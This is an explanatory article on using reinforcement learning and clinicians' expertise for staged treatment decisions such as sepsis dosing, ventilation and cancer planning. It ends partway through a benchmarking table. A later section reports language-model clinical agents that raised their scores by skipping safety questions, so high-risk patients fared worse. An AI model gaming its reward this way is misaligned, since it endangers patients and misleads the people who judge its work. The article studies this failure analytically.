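# Combining clinicians' expertise with reinforcement learning for multi-stage treatment decisions

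## How treatment becomes a learning problem, and what clinicians are said to add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions, using a numerical score of the results. Medical researchers use it for illnesses that doctors treat in stages, where each treatment changes the patient's condition and therefore the next decision. Treatment for diabetes, cancer and depression works this way, as does much of intensive care. Statisticians call a rule for choosing treatments in stages a dynamic treatment regime, and they were studying the problem before machine-learning researchers were. In *Medical Knowledge Integration into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues (2024) trace the first regimes built with reinforcement learning methods to papers by Susan Murphy in 2003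 and James Robins in 2004.

Many papers in the field use the example of sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Antibiotics treat the infection, while the intensive care team supports the circulation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, lists the two main ways to do this, which are intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure). Every few hours, doctors must decide again how much of each to give, often with little firm evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials, and that many patients there may be too ill to join one. However, hospitals have very detailed records of how they treated past patients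 and what happened next. Liu and colleagues found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019 that applied reinforcement learning to intensive care, 16 of them about drug dosing.

### States, actions, rewards and values

To turn treatment into a learning problem, researchers divide time into steps of, for example, four hours. The *state* is the patient's condition at the start of a step, including age, existing illnesses, and the latest blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results. The *action* is what the doctor gives during the step, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and the action. Liu and colleagues compare these probabilities to a prognosis.

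The *reward* is the number the program is designed to maximise over time, for example +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment for each state. It works like a written clinical protocol but can use many more details about the individual patient, and it may be a simple table or a neural network. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the total future reward expected if the doctor gives a certain treatment now and follows a stated policy from then on. Accounting for the decisions that follow distinguishes this approach from ordinary prediction. A dose of fluid that improves blood pressure tonight but damages the lungs a few days later should have a low action value, because the value includes the effect of that damage on future reward.

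The right dose may depend on everything that has happened to the patient so far, so the rule should take the whole history as its input. Histories grow quickly, and Yazzourh and colleagues put the practical limit of this approach at about four decisions. The usual alternative is to make the Markov assumption, which is that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, but they consider this often unrealistic in healthcare. For example, a patient whose blood pressure is low after two days of heavy fluids is in a different position from one who arrived with low blood pressure an hour ago. The state must include the fluids given to capture that difference.

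A toy patient will make all this easier to follow. She has sepsis and her blood pressure is drifting down. Leave fluids aside, and suppose the doctor has three choices of vasopressor for the next four hours. Let survival earn 1 and death 0, with no other rewards, so that an action value is simply an estimated chance of survival. (Scoring death as −1 would stretch the scale and leave the ranking of the doses alone.)

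| Dose | Estimated action value | How often clinicians choose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 30% |
| Low | 0.78 | 60% |
| High | 0.80 | 10% |

The last column is the *behaviour policy*, the pattern of treatment clinicians followed in the recorded data. A program that relies only on its estimates will recommend the high dose, which nine out of ten doctors would not give. The high dose scores only 0.02 higher than the low dose, and its estimate comes from a tenth of the records.

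If doctors keep choosing as they do now, the average value of this decision is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 0.758. Giving everybody the low dose would raise it to 0.78, and giving everybody the high dose would raise it to 0.80. So slightly more than half of the possible gain comes from always giving the low dose, which most doctors already choose, and the rest comes from switching to the high dose, which they rarely use.

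### The Bellman equation

Where could a figure like 0.80 come from, when nobody will know for weeks whether the patient survives? The answer is an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In the form that Yazzourh and colleagues give, which does not need the Markov assumption, it reads:

$$Q^*_n(h_n,a_n)=\sum_{s_{n+1}}P(s_{n+1}\mid h_n,a_n)\Big[R_{n+1}(h_n,a_n,s_{n+1})+\gamma\max_{a}Q^*_{n+1}(h_{n+1},a)\Big]$$

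Here $h_n$ is the patient's history up to decision $n$, $a_n$ is the treatment given at that decision, $s_{n+1}$ is a possible next state, and $R_{n+1}$ is the reward received in the move to that state. The history $h_{n+1}$ is $h_n$ with $a_n$ and $s_{n+1}$ added. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Researchers usually set it to 1 when the number of decisions is small and fixed. The star marks the best achievable value.

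The value of a treatment now is the reward earned before the next decision plus the value of the *best* treatment available at that point, averaged over the states the treatment might lead to. Once the program has these values, it can follow the optimal policy by picking the treatment with the highest value at each decision.

Suppose that four hours from now the toy patient will have either improved or worsened. With the best treatment from then on, her chance of survival is 0.90 if she has improved and 0.50 if she has worsened. Her chance of improving is 50% with no dose, 70% with a low dose and 75% with a high dose. The high dose therefore gives her a 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80 chance of survival, compared with 0.78 for the low dose and 0.70 for none. Once the 0.90 and 0.50 are known, choosing the best dose for long-run survival only requires predicting the next four hours.

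### Backward Q-learning

Given that proviso, a natural place to start is the last decision, where there is no future left to estimate. Backward Q-learning, also called fitted Q-iteration, starts there. Yazzourh and colleagues describe it as the most widely used algorithm for learning dynamic treatment regimes. With three decisions per patient, it works as follows.

1. Collect the records: for every patient, the history before each decision, the treatment given and any reward that followed.
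2. Take the third and last decision. Fit a regression that predicts the final reward from the history and the third treatment. This is the estimate $\hat Q_3$.
3. Move back to the second decision. For each patient, compute a target: the reward earned after the second treatment, plus the highest value that $\hat Q_3$ gives to any third treatment for the history this patient had reached.
4. Fit a second regression, which predicts those targets from the history up to the second decision and the second treatment. This is $\hat Q_2$.
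5. Repeat the last two steps for the first decision.
6. The learned policy gives, at each decision, the treatment with the highest estimated value.

Suppose a patient received a sensible second treatment, then a poor third one, and died. The third step keeps her death from counting against the second treatment, because the target replaces the third treatment she got with the best one she could have had. This may let a program learn a policy better than any in the records, but it also lets errors spread. Taking the highest of several estimates favours any that are too high, and the estimate for a rarely used dose is the most likely to be badly wrong. If the regression overrates the high dose at the third decision, the mistake goes into the targets for the second and then for the first.

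The regression can use almost any model, from a linear one to decision trees or a deep neural network. A linear model is easier for a doctor to read. Most applications to real data involve only two or three decisions, because each additional decision adds to the history the regression must handle.

### Why medicine mostly learns offline

Reinforcement learning did not start with old records. In the original form of Q-learning the program acts, sees the result and adjusts. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the rule for adjusting:

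$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

After giving treatment $a$ in state $s$, the program receives a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and it moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new estimate based on $r$ and $s'$. It must also try treatments other than the one it currently rates highest, and a common method is to choose at random a small share of the time. Mathematicians have proved that the simple tabular version of this procedure reaches the right values if the program tries every action in every state infinitely often.

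Meeting that condition in a video game takes only computer time. In intensive care, it would mean giving patients treatments at random, including ones every doctor expects to harm them. So medicine mostly uses *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from past records instead of experimenting on new patients. But phone apps that send prompts about exercise or medication can experiment as they go, because a badly timed message does little damage, and researchers also train programs on simulated patients.

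The sequential multiple assignment randomised trial falls between the two. Investigators assign patients to a treatment at random and then, at each later stage, randomise some or all of them again. The CATIE trial followed 1,460 people with schizophrenia in this way for 18 months, and STAR*D enrolled 4,041 with major depression. Such trials are the best source of data for learning a treatment regime, but Yazzourh and colleagues note that they are scarce because they are expensive and difficult to run. Most work therefore uses hospital records, most often from MIMIC, a public database of intensive care stays. Its third version covers admissions to a Boston teaching hospital from 2001 to 2012.

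Hospital records can mislead because doctors choose treatments for reasons, whereas a randomised trial assigns them by chance. Suppose doctors give high doses of vasopressor mainly to patients who look grey and clammy, but nobody records their appearance. High doses will then be associated with more deaths, and a program may conclude that the dose caused them. This is *confounding*, a distortion that arises when something affects both which treatment a patient gets and how the patient fares. Offline methods normally assume that the records contain every such factor. The records alone cannot confirm this, so judging the assumption depends heavily on someone who knows the ward.

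### Judging a policy nobody has used

Suppose a program has produced a policy and the hospital wants to know whether it is any good before letting it near a patient. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating from past records how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used. A standard technique is importance sampling. The idea is to look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and to give each of them extra weight according to how unusual that was. Writing $\pi_0$ for the behaviour policy and $\pi_1$ for the new one, a record with $T$ decisions gets the weight

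$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and the estimated value of the new policy is the average of weight times outcome over all the records.

If the toy patient faces the same three choices five times in a row, and clinicians choose in the same proportions each time, the chance that a record contains five low doses is 0.6⁵, or about 8 in 100. To evaluate the policy "always give the low dose", each of those records gets a weight of about 13, and every other record gets zero. A few thousand patients will provide hundreds of matching records, enough for a usable estimate.

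A patient's record matches the policy "always give the high dose" only if the doctor chose the high dose all five times, which has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A database of 100,000 such patients would contain one match on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none. If there is one match, it gets a weight of 100,000, and the estimate for the policy depends entirely on that patient's outcome. The high dose might be better, but the records can hardly show whether it is, because doctors seldom do what the policy recommends and the chance of a match falls tenfold with each decision.

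Weighted importance sampling reduces the problem a little by dividing by the total of the weights instead of the number of records. If 8 patients in 100 received five low doses and 6 of those 8 survived, the plain method gives 0.77 and the weighted one gives 6/8, or 0.75. The weighted method introduces some bias, but its estimates vary less from sample to sample. It still needs records that match the treatment plan at every step, and these become rare as the number of decisions grows. Three days of four-hour steps make 18 decisions, and only about 1 record in 10,000 would show the low dose at all 18, even though it is the popular choice.

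### The AI Clinician

The most prominent attempt to do all this with real patients is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It is now dated, but much of the later work uses its set-up.

The team took 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC, built the model on 80% of them and used the rest to choose between versions of it. They ran the final test on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States. They divided each patient's record, which covered up to 72 hours, into four-hour steps with 48 variables each. A clustering algorithm grouped these steps into 750 types, which served as the states.

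The team divided fluids into five levels, no fluid and four bands of increasing volume, and did the same with vasopressors, which gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted nearly as much as an early one. With so many steps, the team needed the Markov assumption. The team estimated the probability of moving from one state to another by counting how often each move occurred in the records, then solved for the best policy directly instead of running backward Q-learning.

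The team restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often by leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

The team built 500 candidate models, scored them by weighted importance sampling and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound. A policy that always takes its recommended action would get a weight of zero at its first disagreement with the clinicians, so they evaluated a softened version that takes that action 99% of the time. On a scale from −100 to +100, the AI policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 in the test hospitals, against 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor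 than doctors gave. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

The best-known result is that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the system recommended, and rose as doses moved further away in either direction. Because doctors chose which patients got which doses, confounding could explain some or all of this pattern. Critics soon attacked the evaluation, and in their reply Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

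### Four claims about adding clinicians

The AI Clinician learned from doctors' records, but nobody asked those doctors to explain their reasoning. A large body of work tries to include more of clinicians' knowledge, and a 2024 review by Yazzourh and colleagues is a good guide to the methods. They argue that both doctors and patients may be apprehensive about a learned policy, and that a partnership between the program and medical experts would increase confidence in its recommendations and make the technology easier to adopt. It would also give better results than either the program or the experts achieve alone, and shorten the time the program needs to learn.

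All four are plausible. The sources that the review cites for them are a weaker foundation than one might expect.

To support its claim about confidence, it cites a 2023 article by Tamlin Love, Ritesh Ajoodha and Benjamin Rosman on learning from unreliable experts. Their poster, *Harnessing the wisdom of an unreliable crowd for autonomous decision making*, describes a program that faces something like a medical diagnosis problem and must work out which of several experts to believe, when some are wrong or even malicious. This work is about how far the program should trust the doctor; whether the doctor will trust the program is a separate question that needs doctors to answer it. It also deals with a single decision rather than a course of treatment. If anything, this work supports the claim about speed, since Love's thesis on the same problem, *Learning who to trust*, reports that the program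 learned faster with reliable advisers than without any.

On adoption, the review cites Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), who argue in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* that medicine needs more than programs whose workings an engineer can trace. It also needs what they call causability, a measure of how good an explanation is for the person receiving it, much as usability measures how good a tool is for its user. This is a reasonable account of what might make doctors willing to use a system, but it is an argument and doesn't count how many hospitals or doctors adopted one.

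The boldest of the four claims, that clinicians and a program together get better results than either alone, rests on two surveys. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) offers researchers in human-computer interaction principles for designing systems that learn from people. The other survey, by Guangliang Li and colleagues, covers programs that learn from rewards a person gives directly. Yazzourh and colleagues note that such programs generally need live interaction, which in medicine would mean live patients. Testing the claim clinically would require comparing doctors alone, the program alone, and the two together.

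The review gives no citation for its sentence about learning time, but it later describes two relevant studies. Adam Gaweda and colleagues simulated drug dosing in kidney failure in 2005, and Chao Yu and colleagues worked on ventilation and sedation in intensive care in 2020. So the claim has some direct support, at least from experiments on a computer. For methods that pass control back and forth between doctor and program, the reviewers acknowledge that "concrete evidence of their implementation is currently lacking".

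### Where the expertise goes in

"Adding clinical expertise" can mean different things, and the four claims need not hold for all of them. Yazzourh and colleagues organize their survey by the five points at which this expertise enters.

Clinicians can contribute first to the choice of data. Before any learning starts, somebody has to decide which measurements make up the state and which possible confounders to include. In *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations*, Ferstad, Fox and colleagues (2025) built policies for the remote care of young people with type 1 diabetes, and they present the importance of clinical knowledge as their main contribution. Clinicians can next help define the reward. They either say what counts as a good outcome or judge which of two patients' courses went better, and the program infers a reward from their answers.

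Clinicians' expertise can also be used to adjust the values. If doctors know that a patient who has not responded to a low dose needs more, the programmer can lower the toy patient's 0.78 for the low dose once she has failed to respond to it. A fourth option is to change the training objective, the quantity the program maximises while it learns. Adding a penalty for departing from clinicians' recorded choices pulls the recommendation back towards the low dose, which 60% of them give. The penalty would not have to be large, because the values of the two doses differ by only 0.02. Finally, the doctor can use her expertise after the learning is over, when the program can show her both the low dose at 0.78 and the high dose at 0.80 and let her choose.

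## The view that clinicians should define the goal

The reward defines a program's goal, so many researchers think clinicians' knowledge should go into the reward first. Two intensive care doctors may disagree about whether the toy patient should get the low dose or the high one. They may still agree that a survivor who went home after a week did better than one who left after two months, on dialysis and unable to walk. A reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death gives both survivors the same score.

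Survival has other weaknesses as a goal. The result comes only once, after perhaps 18 decisions, and does not show which of them helped. It also depends on much that the doctor cannot change. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), who work on ventilators, point out in *IntelliLung* that the underlying disease and the patient's other illnesses affect mortality, so they prefer a measure tied more closely to ventilation. Doctors watch a patient's signs to judge whether a treatment is working, long before 90-day survival is known. A reward built from those signs can give the program feedback at every step, which may also speed up learning.

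The main appeal of this argument is that a program that takes only the goal from doctors can look for a better way to reach it, including treatments they would not choose. A program that copies their doses is unlikely to do much better than they do.

This view assumes that clinicians agree about what a good clinical course looks like, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians separately read 150 discharge summaries and graded each patient's course from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.917 on a statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their grades were within one point of each other 99.8% of the time. These figures are a little less impressive than they sound, because the bottom two grades are for patients who died, the top three are for survivors,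 and a discharge summary records whether the patient died.

The same scale ranks every survivor above everyone who died, even survivors who had severe complications and were close to death when they left. Some patients would rank death above that outcome, which raises the question of whose goal the scale represents.

### Writing the reward by hand

The most direct method is to sit down with clinicians and write a formula. Yousuf and colleagues did this for mechanical ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient and can injure the lungs if the settings are too forceful. Their project has 15 medical and technical partners in Europe. Clinicians helped choose the patients, states, actions and rewards, and took part in planning the evaluation. Together they settled on a main goal of getting patients off the ventilator sooner and a secondary goal of keeping their oxygen, blood acidity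 and circulation within safe limits. The reward at each step has three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{range}} + r_{\text{tp}} + r_{\text{vfd}}$$

The first term, the range reward, is the weighted share of seven measurements that are within their safe ranges. Experienced physicians helped identify the measurements and the ranges.

| Measurement | Safe range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3–7.45 | 2 |
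| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 55–80 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, blood sample (%) | 88–96 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, skin sensor (%) | 88–96 | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 28–55 | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 60–109 | 1 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70–109 | 1 |

The weights add up to 12. A patient whose pH and heart rate are out of range, but whose other measurements are in range, scores 9/12, or 0.75. Oxygen accounts for half of the total weight, and its upper limits matter as much as the lower ones because too much oxygen is also associated with higher mortality. The targets are for people on ventilators, so an oxygen saturation of 98%, which is normal in a healthy person, scores nothing.

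The second term is a time penalty of −1 at every step. The range reward is at most 1, so a step with perfect measurements totals zero and any other step totals less. Without the penalty, a program could accumulate reward by keeping a stable patient on the machine.

The third term rewards ventilator-free days, the main outcome in several large ventilation trials. The count starts from a maximum, usually 28 or 30 days, and subtracts the days spent on the ventilator. With a maximum of 28, a patient who comes off after 8 days and stays off gets 20. If she comes off after 8 days and dies on day 15, she gets 7 for the days in between. Many researchers would give her 0, the same as a patient who died on the ventilator, but Yousuf and colleagues wanted to distinguish the two. A patient who comes off on day 5 and needs the tube back on day 7 gets only 2, which discourages removing it too early. The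 team divides the count by the maximum, multiplies it by an adjustable weight, and adds the result at every step.

A clinician can read this formula and disagree with parts of it. She might say that a heart rate of 65 is fine, or that oxygen should not count three times. But the formula also has to include how many points a ventilator-free day is worth compared with an hour of acidic blood, which she would find harder to say.

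### Inferring the goal from what doctors did

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain clinicians' recorded behaviour, so clinicians don't have to be asked to state the goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward and finding a policy that does well by it.

1. Describe each patient state by features that might matter, such as blood pressure, lactate in the blood and the number of failing organs.
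2. Guess a weight for each feature, and let the reward be the weighted sum.
3. Find the policy that would earn the most under that reward.
4. Compare the courses that policy would produce with the recorded ones. If doctors kept blood pressure higher than the policy does, raise its weight.
5. Repeat the previous two steps until the two sets of courses look alike.

Researchers have used this approach to model clinicians' decisions about sepsis and ventilation. It is appealing because doctors often cannot state their goals as numbers, but the treatments they choose may show what they are trading off. The doctors contribute only the record of those choices.

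The method rests on the assumption that they acted well. In the usual softer form, doctors choose each treatment with a probability that grows with its value, so that

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(Q(s,b)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how often they pick something other than the best treatment. In the toy example, clinicians give the low dose six times as often as the high one. The formula then implies that the low dose is worth more by $\tau \ln 6$, about $1.8\tau$. Yet the estimates from survival put the high dose ahead by 0.02.

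Doctors may be choosing the low dose because they are weighing a harm that measuring survival alone would miss, such as damage to fingers and toes from a drug that narrows blood vessels. In that case, the inferred reward reflects real expertise. But the low dose may also be just the ward's habit, which the method has mistaken for a goal. The records are consistent with both explanations. Tan and colleagues think the assumption often fails in practice, because doctors differ in skill, hospitals differ in their protocols, and patients vary.

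There is also a mathematical difficulty, because many different rewards fit the same treatment record. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, all treatments are equally good, so any record is consistent with doctors acting optimally. Every version of the method therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among rewards, and the programmer supplies that rule.

### Learning the goal from comparisons

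In preference learning, a judge compares two patients' courses and says which went better, and the program finds a reward that agrees with as many of these judgements as possible. This requires less than either of the other methods, because nobody has to write a formula or assume that the recorded treatment was good.

The standard link between rewards and judgements is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards of courses A and B, the probability that the judge prefers A is

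$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If the totals are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either course. If A's total is higher by 1.1, the judge prefers A 75% of the time, and if it is higher by 2.2, 90% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both totals does not change these probabilities. Because each total is a sum over steps, the program can also learn which steps were good from judgements that compare whole courses. This takes a great many comparisons, since one judgement covering 18 steps gives little information about any single step.

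Researchers tested the idea on simulated patients before applying it to real records. In 2012 Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues, and separately Riad Akrour and colleagues, tried preference-based methods on a computer model of chemotherapy, in which a stronger dose shrinks the tumour faster but is more toxic to the patient. With these methods, nobody had to decide how many points of toxicity equal a death. Fürnkranz's team took the preferences from a fixed rule rather than from clinicians. The rule ranked survival above death, and ranked one survivor above another only if both the tumour and the toxicity were smaller. Akrour's team also did without clinicians, using a simulated expert, and their program learned a competent policy from a few dozen rankings. That suggested a real doctor might be willing to provide enough rankings, although a real doctor would be less consistent.

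#### Preferences from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues found a way to get preferences for thousands of real patients without asking anyone. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of what happened, and the summary often makes it clear how well things went. The team took 25,370 intensive care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database behind the AI Clinician. They gave the summaries to GPT-OSS-120B, a language model whose weights are public, with instructions to grade each course as an expert would:

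- 1: death after a rapid decline, possibly preventable, with little response to treatment
- 2: death after a long and largely irreversible illness
- 3: survival with severe unresolved complications
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with a good recovery

A language model produced the preferences from notes that doctors had written for other purposes. Clinicians took part directly by checking the grades. On the 150 summaries, the model's agreement with the three clinicians was 0.910, nearly the same as their agreement with one another.

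The model also gave each summary a relevance score between 0 and 1, for how much it had to say about treating sepsis. The team then paired patients with different grades and trained a neural network to give the better course a higher total. The network takes the 48 measurements that make up the state, plus the doses of fluid and vasopressor, and gives a reward for that step. For a pair with grades $y_i > y_j$ and relevance scores $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$, the quantity to minimise is

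$$(y_i-y_j)\,\eta_i\eta_j\,\log\Big(1+\exp\big(m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)\big)\Big)$$

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with a factor in front and a margin $m_{ij}$. The factor gives more weight to clear contrasts. A pair graded 5 and 2, with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.5, gets a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35. A pair graded 5 and 4, with both scores at 0.9, gets 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The margin grows with the gap in grades, so the loss pushes a 5 further from a 1 than from a 4.

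The resulting reward correlated more strongly than a survival-only reward with recovery, measured as days alive and free of organ support in the first week (0.48 against 0.38). As expected, the survival-only reward correlated more strongly with death (−0.64 against −0.57). When the team shuffled the grades among patients and trained again, the correlations nearly vanished, so the summaries were contributing real information.

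Next the team trained one policy on each reward, using the same offline algorithm, and examined outcomes for patients whose doctors departed from each policy's advice. Departures from the new policy and from the survival-based one had nearly the same association with death. Departures from the new policy were associated with fewer days free of organ support and a longer time to come out of shock than departures from the other policies. The pattern held in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though more weakly. Clinicians did not grade the policies' recommendations.

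Tan and colleagues describe these results as associations and make no causal claim. In milder cases, the learned reward penalises higher doses, and the policy recommends very little treatment. But if doctors gave higher doses to patients who worried them for reasons missing from the 48 measurements, the network will attribute those patients' worse summaries to the dose. Confounding can therefore bias the reward before the program learns any policy. It can also bias the test, because patients who needed little treatment will both match the policy and do well. The team adjusted for age, severity and several other factors at the start of the stay, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

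### Scoring rules for language-model agents

In 2026 several teams applied the same idea to language models that act as doctors in conversation. The model's actions are questions, test requests and written plans, and the reward is a score on something like a medical school marking sheet.

The largest of these projects is ResidencyRL, from Google, which Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, described in August. The agent starts as Gemini 3.5 Flash and talks to a simulated patient, played by the same model, for up to 60 turns. It then submits a diagnosis, a treatment plan and notes. The team generated about 57,000 cases, some of them with patients who hide a crucial fact or play down an emergency. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marks each consultation on 26 scales from 1 to 5, which the team combines as

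$$R_{\text{primary}}=3\left(\tfrac{2}{9}\,\text{diagnosis}+\tfrac{3}{9}\,\text{management}+\tfrac{1}{9}\,\text{communication}+\tfrac{1}{9}\,\text{notes}+\tfrac{1}{9}\,\text{history}+\tfrac{1}{9}\,\text{style}\right)$$

with each part rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Penalties come off the total. Inventing clinical information costs 2 points, and a contraindicated action, such as prescribing opioids to a patient with a history of addiction, costs 3. One such action therefore wipes out an otherwise perfect consultation.

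The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same case several times. It makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to repeat the rest.

On new cases with difficult patients, marked by the same rules, the share with a good diagnosis score rose from 81% to 88%, and the share with a missed warning sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. The agent's scores for judging urgency also rose, though it underrated urgency about as often as before (4.5% of cases, up from 4.0%). These figures mainly show that the agent learned to score well under the marking rules. On two sets of cases from AgentClinic, an outside benchmark, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.2 and 6.5 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

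The strongest evidence comes from clinicians' evaluations. Board-certified clinicians compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which came from the trained agent, and preferred the trained agent overall in 87.6% of pairs. On the safety of the treatment plan, they rated over half the pairs as ties, preferring the trained agent in 42.3% and the original in 3.1%. Oncologists who reviewed 100 cancer cases found that the trained agent took more targeted histories and spotted warning signs earlier. They also found that it tended to ask several questions at once, which might overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis.

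Clinicians thus played a large part in evaluating ResidencyRL and influenced its reward indirectly. The scales for communication and notes come from established instruments for assessing doctors, and those for diagnosis and management build on earlier clinical evaluations. A language model did all the scoring during training.

#### Rewarding agreement with an oncologist

*Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward more closely to individual doctors, using the records of 950 patients in San Francisco. The agent, a small language model called Llama-3.1-8B, gets a one-line description of a patient and has five turns to request facts from the chart and recommend a first treatment. GPT-5.2 compares the agent's work with what the patient's own oncologist decided and wrote down, and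 awards up to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.2 for a request in the wrong form and 0.4 for running out of turns without a recommendation.

The team chose oncologists' decisions over published guidelines because doctors often have good reasons to depart from a guideline. They also accept that another treatment may be equally defensible, so the marker can give substantial credit for an equivalent one.

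On 142 new patients, training raised the model's average reward from 0.339 to 0.609, while the much larger GPT-5.2 got 0.512 without training on the task. The trained model chose treatments closer to the oncologists' (3.45 points against 2.70), but GPT-5.2 scored higher on reasoning. About two thirds of the gap in total reward between the two models comes from the penalty for not finishing, since GPT-5.2 ran out of turns in 17% of attempts. The small model's training therefore partly taught it to stop asking questions and make a decision.

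Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the cases under the same rules. They averaged 0.573, while the trained model scored 0.600 on the same patients. For choice of treatment, the oncologists scored only 2.9 out of 5, just below the grade for the correct main treatment with something missing. Five turns with an awkward search tool may have given them too little information, or they might have treated those patients differently from their colleagues, in which case the score partly measures resemblance to one particular doctor. Chen and colleagues regard the comparison as only suggestive because it is so small. The oncologists provided the reference answers and a human baseline, but did not judge the agent's recommendations.

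Neither project trains its agent on the consequences of treatment. ResidencyRL's simulator does not model what a prescribed drug does to the patient, and no time passes in the colon cancer study. Both agents learn to ask a series of questions and then write a plan that a grader approves. They do not learn to decide what to do four hours later if the first dose has not worked.

#### When a better score hides a worse procedure

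A higher score can also come from worse behavior. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built three artificial tasks simple enough that the best strategy can be calculated exactly. The agent, a small medical language model, asks about findings one at a time and then chooses an action. Its reward is the action's value given the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question, so an action worth 0.90 chosen after three questions gives a reward of 0.81.

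In the diagnosis task, training on this reward raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285. But the agent went from asking 2.5 questions per patient to 1.8, while the best strategy asks nearly 4. In one case of abdominal pain that was an emergency, the best strategy checks four findings and starts emergency treatment. The trained agent, in half of its attempts, asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital. Its average score on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, but only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so this illustrates what can go wrong but is a poor estimate of how often it does.

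Murphy and Saenz then added a bonus during training for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. With the bonus, the average rose to 0.313 on the original scale. In the 35 moderate-risk cases, the bonus raised the chance that at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best strategy from 38% to 67%.

A third experiment, on medication refills, began with an agent that had already learned a careful procedure from examples. Training on the plain reward raised its overall average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. It had stopped asking many of the questions that protected them. Murphy and Saenz conclude that this kind of training can improve, preserve or degrade a procedure, depending on the task, the starting model and the reward. They set the values of the actions by hand, and clinical experts have not validated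 those values.

### How much a small change in the reward matters

These results raise the main objection to putting clinicians' expertise in the reward. Clinicians may be able to recognize a good course of treatment, but the reward has to be specified in numbers. If modest changes to those numbers lead to different treatment, the policy may reflect the choices of whoever picked them more than any doctor's judgment.

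Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, tested this with five versions of a reward on a simulated patient built from real ventilator records. Given the patient's condition and a setting, the simulator finds the 100 most similar moments in the records, keeps those where doctors used that setting, and estimates from them what will happen next. If doctors never used that setting in similar patients, the simulator marks the action as anomalous, deducts 10 points and ends the run.

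The default reward adds points for each vital sign in range and subtracts points for abrupt changes in the patient or the settings. It also subtracts 1 point per hour, then adds 10 points at the end if the patient met published criteria for removing the breathing tube or subtracts 10 if not. Chang and Kuo trained seven algorithms on each version.

| Change to the default reward | What happened |
|---|---|
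| No penalty for abrupt changes in settings | Slightly better results for two algorithms |
| No rewards or penalties for vital signs along the way | Shorter runs and earlier readiness to remove the tube |
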